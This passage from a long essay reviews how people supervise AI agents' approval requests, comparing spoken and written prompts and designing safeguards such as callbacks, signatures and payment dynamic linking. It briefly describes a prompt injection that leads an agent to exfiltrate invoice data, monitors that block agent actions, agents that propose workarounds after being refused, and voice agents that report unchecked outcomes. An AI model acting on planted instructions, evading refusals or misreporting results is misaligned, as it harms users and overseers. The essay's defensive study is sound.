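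The paper found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. Six involved both problems. Model mistakes contributed to 168 reports and harness failures to 218, so user review was seldom the only problem.

In most of these 105 cases, there was no prompt for the user to misread. Zhong and colleagues also attribute this to fatigue, since people who face hundreds of prompts in a session tend to turn them off. That is plausible, but the count would also include users who turned prompts off on the first day because the agent seemed reliable. The reports also cannot show how often prompts work, because a developer who refuses to let an agent delete a folder has no reason to post a complaint on a public forum.

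Rejection rates in Claude Code are better evidence that content matters when people have something they can check. Users reject 39% of plans, which describe in advance what the agent intends to do, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of the difference must come from people rejecting plans just because they would prefer another approach.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that those who reviewed code carefully did not review agents' actions significantly more carefully than others did. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. General carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain these approvals. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an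 agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Perhaps diffs give them something concrete to check, or perhaps people who inspect diffs are more cautious about actions anyway.

### Trust in a reliable agent

A request is worth checking if the chance that it is bad, multiplied by the chance that the operator would notice and by the damage avoided, outweighs the effort of checking. An edit that the operator can undo with one command may not meet that test, while the deletion of a customer database nearly always will. An operator who checks the deletion but not the edit is not being careless, even if their record shows long runs of approvals.

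In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of developers said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. About a third said they supervise an agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times.

Usage data partly support this account. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Operators who were tired and had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more. But an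 interruption often comes after the agent has acted, which is too late to prevent a payment or a password leak.

Other evidence suggests that trust is not always well calibrated, because developers with more reason to check agents' requests reported checking them less. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure someone, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

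These survey answers come from a single point in time, and developers who know about incidents may be more candid about their habits. They may also rely on other safeguards, such as a sandbox (a closed environment that limits which files the agent can reach), although Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with more safeguards. Most requests are harmless, so reasonable trust probably explains a good part of the 97%, but it does not explain why so few testers stopped a plainly dangerous command.

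Salerno and colleagues warn that an operator who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so software that learns from past approvals should not treat them as evidence that the operator wants the same decision made automatically in future.

### Whether people do better with rules of their own

If repeated prompts wear people down, letting them decide in advance might help. Yan tested this in an experiment whose analysis plan was registered before data collection. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions in a day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required eleven of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions nobody had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing the trip publicly.

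One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on only ten, including all seven cases of overreach, because an AI model had already approved the other eight. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

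| Who decided | Overreach refused or blocked | Share of overreach prompts approved |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, for every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI model first, then participant | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Participant's own rules, then participant | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically significant relative to the first group but not the second. Yan added participants to this third group after the original random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger without them.

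Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules decided little in advance. When the assistant then asked, they usually agreed. Participants approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any required action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Nearly half the group approved at least one action of a kind they had said beforehand they would never want.

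Fatigue does not explain this well. The group with rules approved more of the bad requests, even though they saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average, compared with 18 for those who decided everything) and spent slightly longer on each (about nine seconds, compared with about eight). Selection may explain part of the difference in approvals, because participants who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it. But it cannot explain the lower overall protection, since that figure includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" felt that the precaution was already in place. Yan's data cannot show whether they felt this way, but participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

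The first group's decisions provide a rare measure of how well people review written requests. The group refused 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the required actions, which makes d′ about 1.81 and c about 0.66. They could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but leaned towards approval, much like listener A in the invented example near the start. Some of their approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users might have welcomed. Excluding that action, the group refused about 68% of the overreach.

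This is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, even though Anthropic's testers were professionals and its planted commands were clearly dangerous. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", and more than a third of their requests were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones. People evidently give some written requests a fair amount of scrutiny and others almost none, so an experiment comparing written and spoken requests could favor either one, depending on the kind of written prompt it uses.

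## Supervising AI agents that speak

An operator who reads an approval prompt can reread the command. Some agents now talk to people instead, often while they are doing something else. These agents mostly ask about messages and purchases, which matter less than changes to a company's servers but can be just as hard to undo.

### What current products ask aloud

In a car, Google's assistant Gemini can place calls, send text messages and start navigation, according to Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car*. When a driver dictates a message, Gemini repeats it and asks whether to send it. The driver can then send, cancel or change it, according to Google's *Send and receive messages*. The instructions describe this repetition as spoken and do not mention a written copy on the car's display.

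The display does show some things in writing. A picture in Google's *Gemini is here for Android Auto* shows the driver's spoken question on the left of the screen and three restaurants on a map on the right. Gemini Live, the assistant's conversational mode, seems to show less. A reviewer for Android Authority wished it would display information related to the question.

Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* that cars are also getting Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on the user's data. Gemini may then fill in an address that the driver never said aloud, and the driver would have to check that too.

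Amazon's assistant Alexa+ can spend money. Amazon's *About Food Ordering with Alexa+* explains that a customer can build an order by voice, but that "checkout" brings up a summary screen with the delivery address and payment method. This final written check matters because Alexa cannot cancel the order afterwards. For rides, restaurant tables and tickets, Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* mentions a confirmation email, which arrives too late to prevent a mistaken booking.

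Customers can also set a four-digit code that Alexa requires before a purchase, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*. The code may stop a child from ordering toys, but someone can say it without checking the order.

Customers complete three times more purchases on devices with Alexa+ than with the older Alexa, according to an interview in Modern Retail (2026). People may buy more carelessly from a fluent assistant, or the new one may just be easier to use and able to do more. A count of purchases, like an approval rate, is weak evidence of how carefully people check a request before agreeing to it.

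Sometimes the person who hears the agent is not the one who supervises it. Owners of Google's Pixel 11 phone can test a feature in which Gemini phones businesses on their behalf (TechSpot, *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you*, 2026). In call centres, the customer hears the agent and gives the approval. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes Yuma Voice AI, which identifies callers, looks up their orders, asks for spoken confirmation and then changes an address or issues a refund. The firm gets transcripts and can have a human take over, but the refund may have gone out before anyone reads them. This description comes from the vendor, and the survey notes that it is not an independent evaluation.

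### Progress reports in a car

Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, tested how an agent should talk while it works. They put 45 people, all from one car company, in a full-size mock-up of a car with a loudspeaker and a tablet as the centre display. Participants read requests aloud, such as one for the fastest route to a Mr Bergheim, who had emailed his address, with a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%.

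One version of the assistant worked silently and gave the whole answer at the end. The other announced its plans and results about every five seconds, by voice and on the display, and finished with a summary. Every participant used both versions, half the time while also keeping a simulated car in its lane.

People thought the version with progress reports was faster, although both versions finished at the same moment. They also trusted it more and reported a lower task load. The effect was large for perceived speed (1.01 standard deviations) but small for trust (0.38) and task load (0.26). Task load fell mostly because people were less frustrated. Ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly, so the reports may have made the wait less annoying without making the assistant easier to follow.

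The experiment did not measure whether anyone noticed an error. The researchers scripted every answer and told participants that the study was about how the assistant gave feedback, not how well the AI performed. Participants even rated the talkative version 0.60 standard deviations better at handling risks, although both versions followed a script. So this is evidence that progress reports raise trust whether or not the agent deserves it. The experiment does not compare speech with text, because both versions used the loudspeaker and the display.

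Progress reports might still help people catch mistakes. In the longer task, participants heard after about ten seconds which Bergheim the assistant had found, while the silent version said nothing for the first 33 seconds. With progress reports, a driver who knows two people named Bergheim could step in much earlier. In interviews, participants wanted the assistant to check with them before it contacted anyone, but they also wanted it to talk less once it had proved reliable. A quieter assistant would give them fewer chances to notice its first serious mistake, when approval fatigue may already have set in.

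People who cannot see a screen need spoken reports. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent for blind and low-vision users that pauses to let them make choices and gives audio feedback at each step. Participants rated their awareness of its results at 6.4 on average, compared with 4.6 for an OpenAI browser agent. These ratings measure how aware people felt, and someone who feels well informed can still miss an error.

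### Permission requests in voice assistants

Permission requests are closer to approvals, because the listener has to decide whether to allow something. *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared spoken and written requests from imaginary voice apps. The mildest request from a ride-hailing app was for a pick-up address and first name, which the app would delete after arranging the ride. The most intrusive was for the address and credit card information, which the app could use for anything it deemed helpful, share worldwide and keep for ten years.

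Each of 343 people in the United Kingdom read or heard one request and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to accept it. Listeners were less willing than readers to accept requests of medium intrusiveness (p = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also seemed less willing to accept the mildest requests, but that difference was not significant after correction (p = .117). The two groups showed no sign of differing on the most intrusive requests.

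This counts against the claim that a voice makes people more lenient, but it does not show that listeners judged better. If listeners had been more discerning, they should have been stricter mainly with the most intrusive requests, and the results lean the other way. Listeners and readers also did not differ significantly in how intrusive they found the requests.

Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that spoken requests were unfamiliar and left people feeling less in control. One listener wrote that an AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all", and some wanted a written version or a link when the app asked for more. If people were more cautious because spoken requests were new to them, that caution may fade as they get used to talking assistants.

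The participants could replay the recording as often as they liked, which removes one of the main disadvantages of speech. Real assistants give users less time. Alexa's spoken consent feature, for example, times out after eight seconds and sends the user to the phone app.

In a second experiment, 594 people heard a fitness app's request, which ended "Please choose Decline or Accept", and pressed a button. For some, the researchers sped up one of the two words by 20%, expecting more people to choose the slower one because it would stand out.

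| Version of the recording | Accepted mild request | Accepted medium request | Accepted intrusive request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 87.3% | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| Faster "Decline" | 89.2% | 44.3% | 31.8% |
| Faster "Accept" | 93.8% | 55.8% | 23.3% |

The prediction failed. Acceptance seemed to rise slightly whichever word was faster, but the increase was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two altered versions (p = .047), and they advise caution. The content of the request mattered far more than the delivery, so people evidently took in what they heard.

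That last result is limited because the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 18 seconds on the page, the length of the recording. This makes sense in a test of how speech affects people, but a supervisor of real agents would worry most about operators who say yes before the agent has finished speaking.

### What air traffic control adds

Air traffic control has relied on speech for dangerous work longer than most fields have. When a controller tells a pilot to descend to a certain altitude, the pilot reads the altitude back with the aircraft's call sign. The controller listens and corrects any mistake. Both use standard phrases and say most numbers digit by digit, because similar-sounding numbers are easy to confuse.

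Analyses of recorded American radio traffic in the 1990s found read-back errors in fewer than 1% of messages, but controllers did not correct all of them. A controller who expects the right altitude may hear it even when the pilot says a different one, and a busy controller may already be thinking about the next aircraft. Even at this low rate, errors occur regularly when controllers send thousands of messages a day.

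Pilots and controllers can also exchange written messages through a system called data link. A pilot can reread a text, and a strong accent or a crowded frequency cannot garble it. But typed exchanges take longer than spoken ones, and the pilot has to look down at a display. Pilots also can't overhear messages sent to other aircraft, which would help them picture the traffic around them. Data link therefore changes the kind of work, but it is less clear that it reduces the amount. Controllers still use the radio when something is urgent.

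A read-back works because the person who checks it already knows what the message should be, as when Gemini repeats a text message that the driver has just dictated. This is not the case when an agent proposes its own plan. An operator who repeats "delete the customer database" back to the agent proves that they heard the request, and the agent can correct a misheard name, but it will not object to a bad plan that it proposed itself.

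Read-backs also take attention. A writer for Android Authority complained that the driver is under pressure to answer Gemini's questions promptly and to concentrate on what it reads back. This is only one driver's opinion, but people who resent a check may start saying yes to it automatically.

### One request, spoken and written

Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer database after a backup. It might say, "The backup's finished. Shall I delete the old customer database?" A written request could look like this:

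| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete `crm_customers_eu` |
| Server | `db-prod-2` |
| Backup finished | 02:14 today |
| Last change to the database | 09:52 today |

The written request shows that someone changed the database more than seven hours after the backup finished, so the deletion would destroy records that exist nowhere else. The database also seems to be in use, although the agent called it old. The spoken request leaves out both facts and gives a reassuring premise instead.

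Part of this difference comes from the shorter wording, not the voice. For a fair comparison, the agent would have to say something like, "I'd like to permanently delete the database C-R-M underscore customers underscore E-U on the server D-B prod two. The backup finished at two fourteen this morning, and the last change to the database was at nine fifty-two this morning." This takes about 14 seconds at 180 words a minute, a speed that Leschanowsky and colleagues describe as good for recall.

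Even with the full wording, the listener loses something:

- **Exact names.** The underscores are tedious to hear and easy to forget, and a second database might be called `crm_customers_eu2`.
- **Rereading.** The operator cannot glance back at the backup time and has to ask for it again.
- **Comparison.** To notice the problem, the operator has to remember 02:14 until the agent reaches 09:52. In the table, the two times are on adjacent lines.

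Developers will be tempted to shorten spoken requests, which can change their meaning. *Steering While It Speaks* (2026) describes a spoken morning briefing whose listener could ask for a more general or more detailed version. The system generated 392 candidates to get 163 usable alternatives. Automatic checks flagged 64 lost negations and 86 unsupported additions. Some of these may have been false alarms, but losing the "not" would be serious in a sentence such as "the backup does not include this morning's orders".

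The listener also gains something:

- **Free eyes.** The operator can look at the server's own records while the agent talks.
- **Quick questions.** "When did anyone last change it?" takes two seconds to ask and would expose the problem, provided that the agent looks up the answer.
- **Audible urgency.** A sharp tone can tell an operator across the room that a disk is about to fill up. But a developer chooses the tone, so it is weak evidence that the matter is really urgent.

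The quick question is the most valuable of these and also the least certain. Xu and colleagues warn that when a voice agent smoothly confirms something aloud, it may only be reporting the outcome it predicted, without having checked it. The agent in the example might report the backup as finished because it had ordered one to start.

Operators may also rarely ask a speaking agent to repeat itself or adjust the level of detail. The briefing in *Steering While It Speaks* had an "Again" control and controls for more or less detail. Every command given during playback worked, but the author, who was the only listener, almost stopped using them after the first week. In two of the four weekly notes, the author asked to see the current place in the briefing and what a command would do. One person's habits prove little, but they suggest that replaying speech is a poor substitute for reading text.

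### When the operator answers aloud

Speech can distort a person's answer as well as the agent's request. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, treats misheard letters, numbers, names and codes as common. It expects an agent to clarify them before an irreversible operation, and is stricter about this than it would be with a text-based system.

Spoken approval also creates a timing problem. If the operator says, "Yes, delete it. No, wait, not that one," a system built for quick conversation may act on the first three words. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a system starts to act on an interpretation it could still have revised. They cite a test in which models committed to an outdated intention before the speaker's correction arrived. People also click the wrong button, but software can detect when a click is complete.

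Faster replies can also mean more errors. Xu and colleagues describe a system that produces speech and actions together. It responded in 0.65 seconds and averaged 85.6% accuracy on 900 test cases, while a conventional chain of separate components took 2.77 seconds and averaged 91.3%. An extra two seconds is annoying in conversation but matters little before an agent deletes something.

If an agent mishears an operator's refusal as approval, a bad action goes ahead even though the operator judged it correctly. A catch rate based only on what operators meant would miss this failure. Xu and colleagues report that available tests do not yet combine denied, outdated, ambiguous and revoked permissions in spoken interaction while counting both the agent's unsafe actions and its correct refusals to act.

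### A genuine agent and an impostor

A voice can mislead an operator even when the agent is what it appears to be. In *How far should we trust the voice of AI?*, Schmitt (2025) argues that a lifelike voice makes people overestimate what a system can do. She bases this on a review of earlier research and real-world cases, not on a new experiment. If she is right, an operator might approve a deletion because the agent sounds like a competent colleague.

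When an operator trusts a bad proposal that an agent makes sincerely, the operator has identified the agent correctly but misjudged the action. An independent identity check would not help, because the same agent would make the same proposal in its official app. The operator needs to see the action itself and the server's records.

An impostor can also copy the agent's voice. A commercial assistant may speak to millions of customers in the same few voices, so anyone can record one. An assistant's voice was therefore never evidence of who was speaking, whereas colleagues once had some reason to identify a director by voice.

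The impostor would probably not ask for permission to delete a database either, because a "yes" over the phone has no effect if the agent's software accepts approvals only within its own session. The impostor is more likely to ask for something useful elsewhere, such as a password or the four-digit purchase code. An independent check helps in this case, because the real agent's app will show no such request.

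Someone can also imitate the operator to trick the agent into acting. Xu and colleagues stress that recognising a voice is evidence of who spoke but does not authorise the agent to act. A spoken code adds some protection, but anyone in the room can hear it.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

None of this research measures whether operators catch more of an agent's bad actions by reading or by listening. Searches of one large preprint collection found no experiment comparing spoken and written approval of agents' actions, though one may exist elsewhere.

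The closest experiments vary things other than speech, such as screen layout. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four screen layouts to approve or refuse 12 actions that an agent proposed. Two of the layouts presented the same facts in different arrangements. An experiment on speech would also need to keep the facts the same in its spoken and written versions, because otherwise it couldn't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of a shorter message.

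*When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested the timing of confirmation with 48 people. Confirming at intermediate steps cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. Timing might matter even more for speech, since a short request at each step would be easier to remember than one long request at the end, but the experiment did not test that.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In Geipel and Keysar's trivia experiment, listeners missed more false premises than readers did, which suggests that operators would approve more bad actions when they hear requests instead of reading them. Leschanowsky's listeners were less willing to accept some requests, which suggests that operators would refuse more. Both could happen if listeners, like listener B in the invented example near the start, are warier in general but worse at telling which requests deserve suspicion.

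## Designing an approval workflow for requests that arrive by voice or video

A firm cannot wait for an experiment on spoken approvals before deciding how to handle phone calls, but it can choose safeguards that work whether the effect of speech is large or small. The finance manager who hears a request for €48,000 could be wrong about who is asking or what approving it will do, or could see the problem and give in anyway. These failures need different remedies. Training staff to recognise fake voices, for example, would not help if a genuine director misread an account number.

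| Failure | Remedy | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | Call back on a stored number | A few minutes, or longer if nobody answers | The real director may also believe a false story |
| Wrong person | Digitally signed request | Issuing and replacing keys | A thief or a deceived director can produce a valid signature |
| Wrong action | Approval screen that the system fills in | Building and maintaining the software | The system may lack the decisive fact |
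| Wrong action | Code tied to amount and payee | Small for one payment, larger for batches | Works equally well for a criminal's account |
| Pressure | Delay | Late payments | Does little unless someone uses the time to check |
| Pressure | Right to refuse without blame | Some good requests have to wait | Fails if senior staff ignore it |
| Pressure | Second approver who has not heard the pitch | Another person's time and more false stops | The same forged documents may fool both people |

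The approval screen has the most direct experimental support. Support for the other remedies comes mostly from the compliance experiments and frauds described earlier, and from reasoning about how each remedy works.

Few requests justify all seven. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents read low-risk data without asking and that software check medium-risk operations. A person would have to give fresh approval for payments, deletions, permission changes, messages to outsiders and software releases. How many prompts to show is still an open question, because people approve mechanically if they see too many, and a prompt that comes too late may follow an irreversible step.

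*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends setting requirements for human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing them for agents that prove reliable. A firm that does this at least chooses when to relax its checks, instead of letting them slip when operators get tired.

### Checking who is asking

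To call back, the manager ends the video call and phones the director on a number the firm stored before the request arrived. In the earlier probability example, confirmation this way multiplied the odds that a request was genuine by 49, while confirmation through a number the requester supplied left the odds unchanged. The check does not rely on the manager telling a real voice from a cloned one, so better voice clones do not weaken it.

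The three frauds cannot show how many criminals such calls stop, because an attempt that fails at this point seldom reaches the news.

A stored number is only as reliable as the procedure for changing it. A week before making the request, a criminal could phone, pose as the director's assistant and have the director's number changed in the staff directory. The real director may also make a request in good faith but be mistaken, as Fideuram's chairman was. When a request involves new bank details, the manager should also phone the supplier, using a number from the original contract.

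For a caller who claims to be the firm's AI agent, opening the agent's app serves the same purpose.

A digital signature lets the manager verify a request without relying on the caller's voice. The director's device stores a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the text of the request. The manager's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the text. The director can still call to explain the payment, but the manager no longer treats the call as proof of identity.

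The signature proves only that someone used the director's key. A thief with the unlocked phone could sign a request, and so could a director who believes a criminal's story. Staff also need to know that a document from an electronic signature service does not necessarily prove identity. The alleged fraud in New York began with an email sent through such a service.

### Discussing by voice, approving on screen

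An approval workflow can use conversation to clarify ambiguous plans and writing to confirm exact details. An operator might ask a speaking agent why it wants to delete a database, what depends on it and whether there is a less drastic option. The operator would then approve or reject the request on a screen that shows the exact command, the server and the time of the last backup.

The system that will carry out the action has to fill in the approval screen, because a summary written by the agent will repeat any mistake the agent has made. The screen has to show the details as well as the plan. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in one of its details.

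An operator who has just said "yes, go ahead" aloud may still treat the on-screen approval button as a formality. The software should therefore not act on a spoken "yes", and the agent should not ask for one.

### Showing the consequences of an action

Even the exact command may not give a reviewer enough information to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name looks ordinary. Only a reviewer who knows where the file's contents came from can tell that sending it would break the user's rule.

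Consequence-oriented approval makes that connection for the reviewer. A monitor records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's account, and tracks which data went into each file. If a file draws on raw invoice rows, the monitor also traces every file made from it back to those rows. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely result with the user's rule and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown.

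The approval screen shows the user's rule word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. It then describes the combined effect in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment draws on raw invoice rows and this action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that description. The screen does not show the monitor's verdict, so the reviewer has to decide whether the action breaks the rule.

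Eighty volunteers tested this design. Each used one of four layouts to judge six good and six bad requests. The table shows the results, with d′ and c calculated from the pooled rates.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
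| Exact action, user's rule and full log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organising them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for bad requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence layout than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The study had no preregistered analysis, and only 20 people used each layout.

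With more information, the volunteers became better at telling bad requests from good ones and also less lenient. In the used-car experiment near the start, a fuller display made people more lenient. This may be because that display added the AI's own reasoning, while the volunteers here received evidence they could compare with a rule, but the tasks also differed in most other ways.

The consequence layout made no difference for bad requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven out of 30 whether they saw the log or the consequence layout. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

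The monitor can also block actions without human approval. Two small AI models carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. When the monitor blocked every action it classified as a violation or unknown, those figures fell to 6 and 7. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks, down from 104 and 110 out of 120.

These results assume that the monitor has a complete record of the agent's actions. With only part of the record, it detected 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. Blocking the unknown cases also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. The paper suggests sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing, instead of blocking them all.

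A reviewer who trusts the monitor's statements could also be misled by a wrong one, and the experiment did not include wrong statements. It also did not test what happens when bad requests are rare, since half of the requests were bad. People who see one bad request in a thousand may stop reading the statements, however well organised they are.

### Tying the approval to one payment

A fault or an attack can cause software to carry out a different action from the one the reviewer approved. European payment law already has a defence against this, called dynamic linking.

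When a customer makes an electronic payment, the bank must normally require at least two kinds of proof: something only the customer knows, such as a password, something only the customer has, such as a phone, or something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. These produce a code that authorises the payment. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds four requirements for remote payments:

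- The customer must know the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The bank may accept the code only for the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either makes the code invalid.

Suppose the finance manager authorises €48,000 for the supplier's account, and malware then replaces the account number. The code no longer matches the payment, so the bank must not accept it. The regulation doesn't require a particular technology, so the code can rely on a digital signature or another cryptographic method that meets the security requirements.

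Dynamic linking protects the payment the manager approved, but it doesn't check whether the manager should have approved it. If a fake director persuades the manager to enter a criminal's account details, the code will be valid for that account.

Banks may skip the authentication for payees on a customer's list of trusted recipients, but not when the customer adds someone to that list. They may also skip it for dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure. A large firm's invoice payments may therefore never go through dynamic linking.

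For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total amount and the specified payees. Someone asking the European Banking Authority (EBA) about this noted that it is difficult for a file with thousands of account numbers. The requirement's wording also seems to leave a gap, because moving €10,000 from one listed payee to another would change neither the total nor the list of payees. A firm could close this gap by tying its own internal approval to every line of the batch.

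The same principle would work for AI agents. An approval to delete one database would become invalid if the agent changed the database name, the server or the command. EU payment law does not require this, because it covers only payments.

### What is changing in European payment law

EU law already requires dynamic linking, which is authentication that links a remote payment to a specific amount and payee. The EBA explains that the requirement comes from Article 97(2) of the second payment services directive, and the 2018 regulation supplies the details. A new Payment Services Regulation would keep the requirement in Article 85(8) of the agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026).

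The new regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The Portugal Brief dates the Council's decision to 5 November, but the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported the adoption on 29 October. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from late 2028.

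Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before they send a transfer in euros. The new regulation would extend this to all credit transfers. The check helps when a criminal uses a real supplier's name with somebody else's account. It would not have helped at Fideuram if the forged instructions named the companies that held the accounts.

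The agreed text also gives the receiving bank a larger role. If the bank has clear and incontrovertible reasons to suspect fraud, it must withhold the money from the payee and send it back. An unusual payment alone is not sufficient reason. The receiving bank may be useful because it can notice something odd about an account that the sender has never dealt with, as Banco BPI's warning to Fideuram shows.

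The refund rules would do little to help the finance manager. They cover consumers who pay a fraudster posing as their own bank, so a company that pays a fake director would have to try to recover its money another way.

### Making it easier to refuse

A delay helps reviewers who have doubts but would otherwise give in, because they can postpone a payment without refusing it outright. The students in Conrads and Reggiani's experiment agreed somewhat less often by email than in a live text chat, which is indirect evidence that time to think reduces compliance.

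Under the new payment regulation, when a customer raises a spending limit through an app or by phone, the higher limit takes effect after four hours by default. The customer can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change also has to wait. A caller therefore cannot talk the customer out of the safeguard during the same conversation. A firm's own rule should work the same way, so that neither the manager nor the director can waive it on the spot.

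A delay achieves little unless someone uses the time to call the requester back. With a two-day hold on payments to new accounts, Fideuram's Monday transfer would have gone out on Wednesday. Banco BPI warned Fideuram on that same Wednesday, after some of the money had arrived in Portugal, so the hold might have delayed the warning too.

A right to refuse without blame helps staff avoid the awkwardness of implying that a colleague might be a fraud. If the firm never accepts new bank details during a call, the manager can cite the rule without expressing suspicion. The discomfort that Roghanizad and Bohns observed makes this remedy plausible, but they did not test such a rule. The rule will fail if the real director gets angry whenever staff follow it. Directors could help by thanking people who stop their genuine requests.

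When an operator refuses an AI agent's request, the refusal needs to last. An agent that is refused permission to delete a folder may propose moving or emptying it instead, and the operator then has to refuse again. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

### A second approver who has not heard the pitch

Suppose a payment needs approval from two reviewers, each of whom misses 40% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, 16% of bad requests (0.4 × 0.4) will get past both. If the same persuasive call swayed both reviewers, they might miss exactly the same requests, and the firm would still miss 40%.

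The true figure is probably in between. If the two reviewers made identical decisions about half of the requests and independent decisions about the rest, they would together miss 28%. Keeping the second reviewer off the call removes one shared cause of error, but a forged power of attorney could still deceive both. The second reviewer should therefore work from the supplier's file and the payment record, without reading the first reviewer's summary. The back office that stopped the New York wire may have had this advantage, although nobody has said why it acted.

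Two reviewers also stop more good requests. If each has listener A's false-stop rate of 8%, at least one will refuse about 15% of good requests. With the earlier costs of €100 for a false stop and €48,000 for a miss, and one bad request in a thousand, the second reviewer saves about €11.50 per request in misses but adds about €7.40 in false stops, which leaves about €4 to pay for the reviewer's time. If one request in twenty is bad, as might be true of changed bank details, the saving in misses rises to €576 per request. For a routine €480 invoice with the same false-stop cost, that saving would be only about 12 cents if one request in a thousand is bad.

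These calculations assume that the first reviewer checks as carefully as before. Reviewers may check less carefully when they know someone else will also check, and the second may assume the first has done the work. If each missed 60% of bad requests, together they would miss 36% even if their mistakes were independent, which is hardly better than one careful reviewer.

### Making reviewers think first

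Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. In *To trust or to think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 participants. Depending on the version, people had to make their own decision before seeing an AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Cognitive forcing reduced the tendency to follow bad advice, compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation.

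Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this tendency most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. An employer might therefore get complaints about a design that works, and the least attentive reviewers may gain the least from it. The experiment used written advice, so applying its findings to phone calls is an extrapolation.

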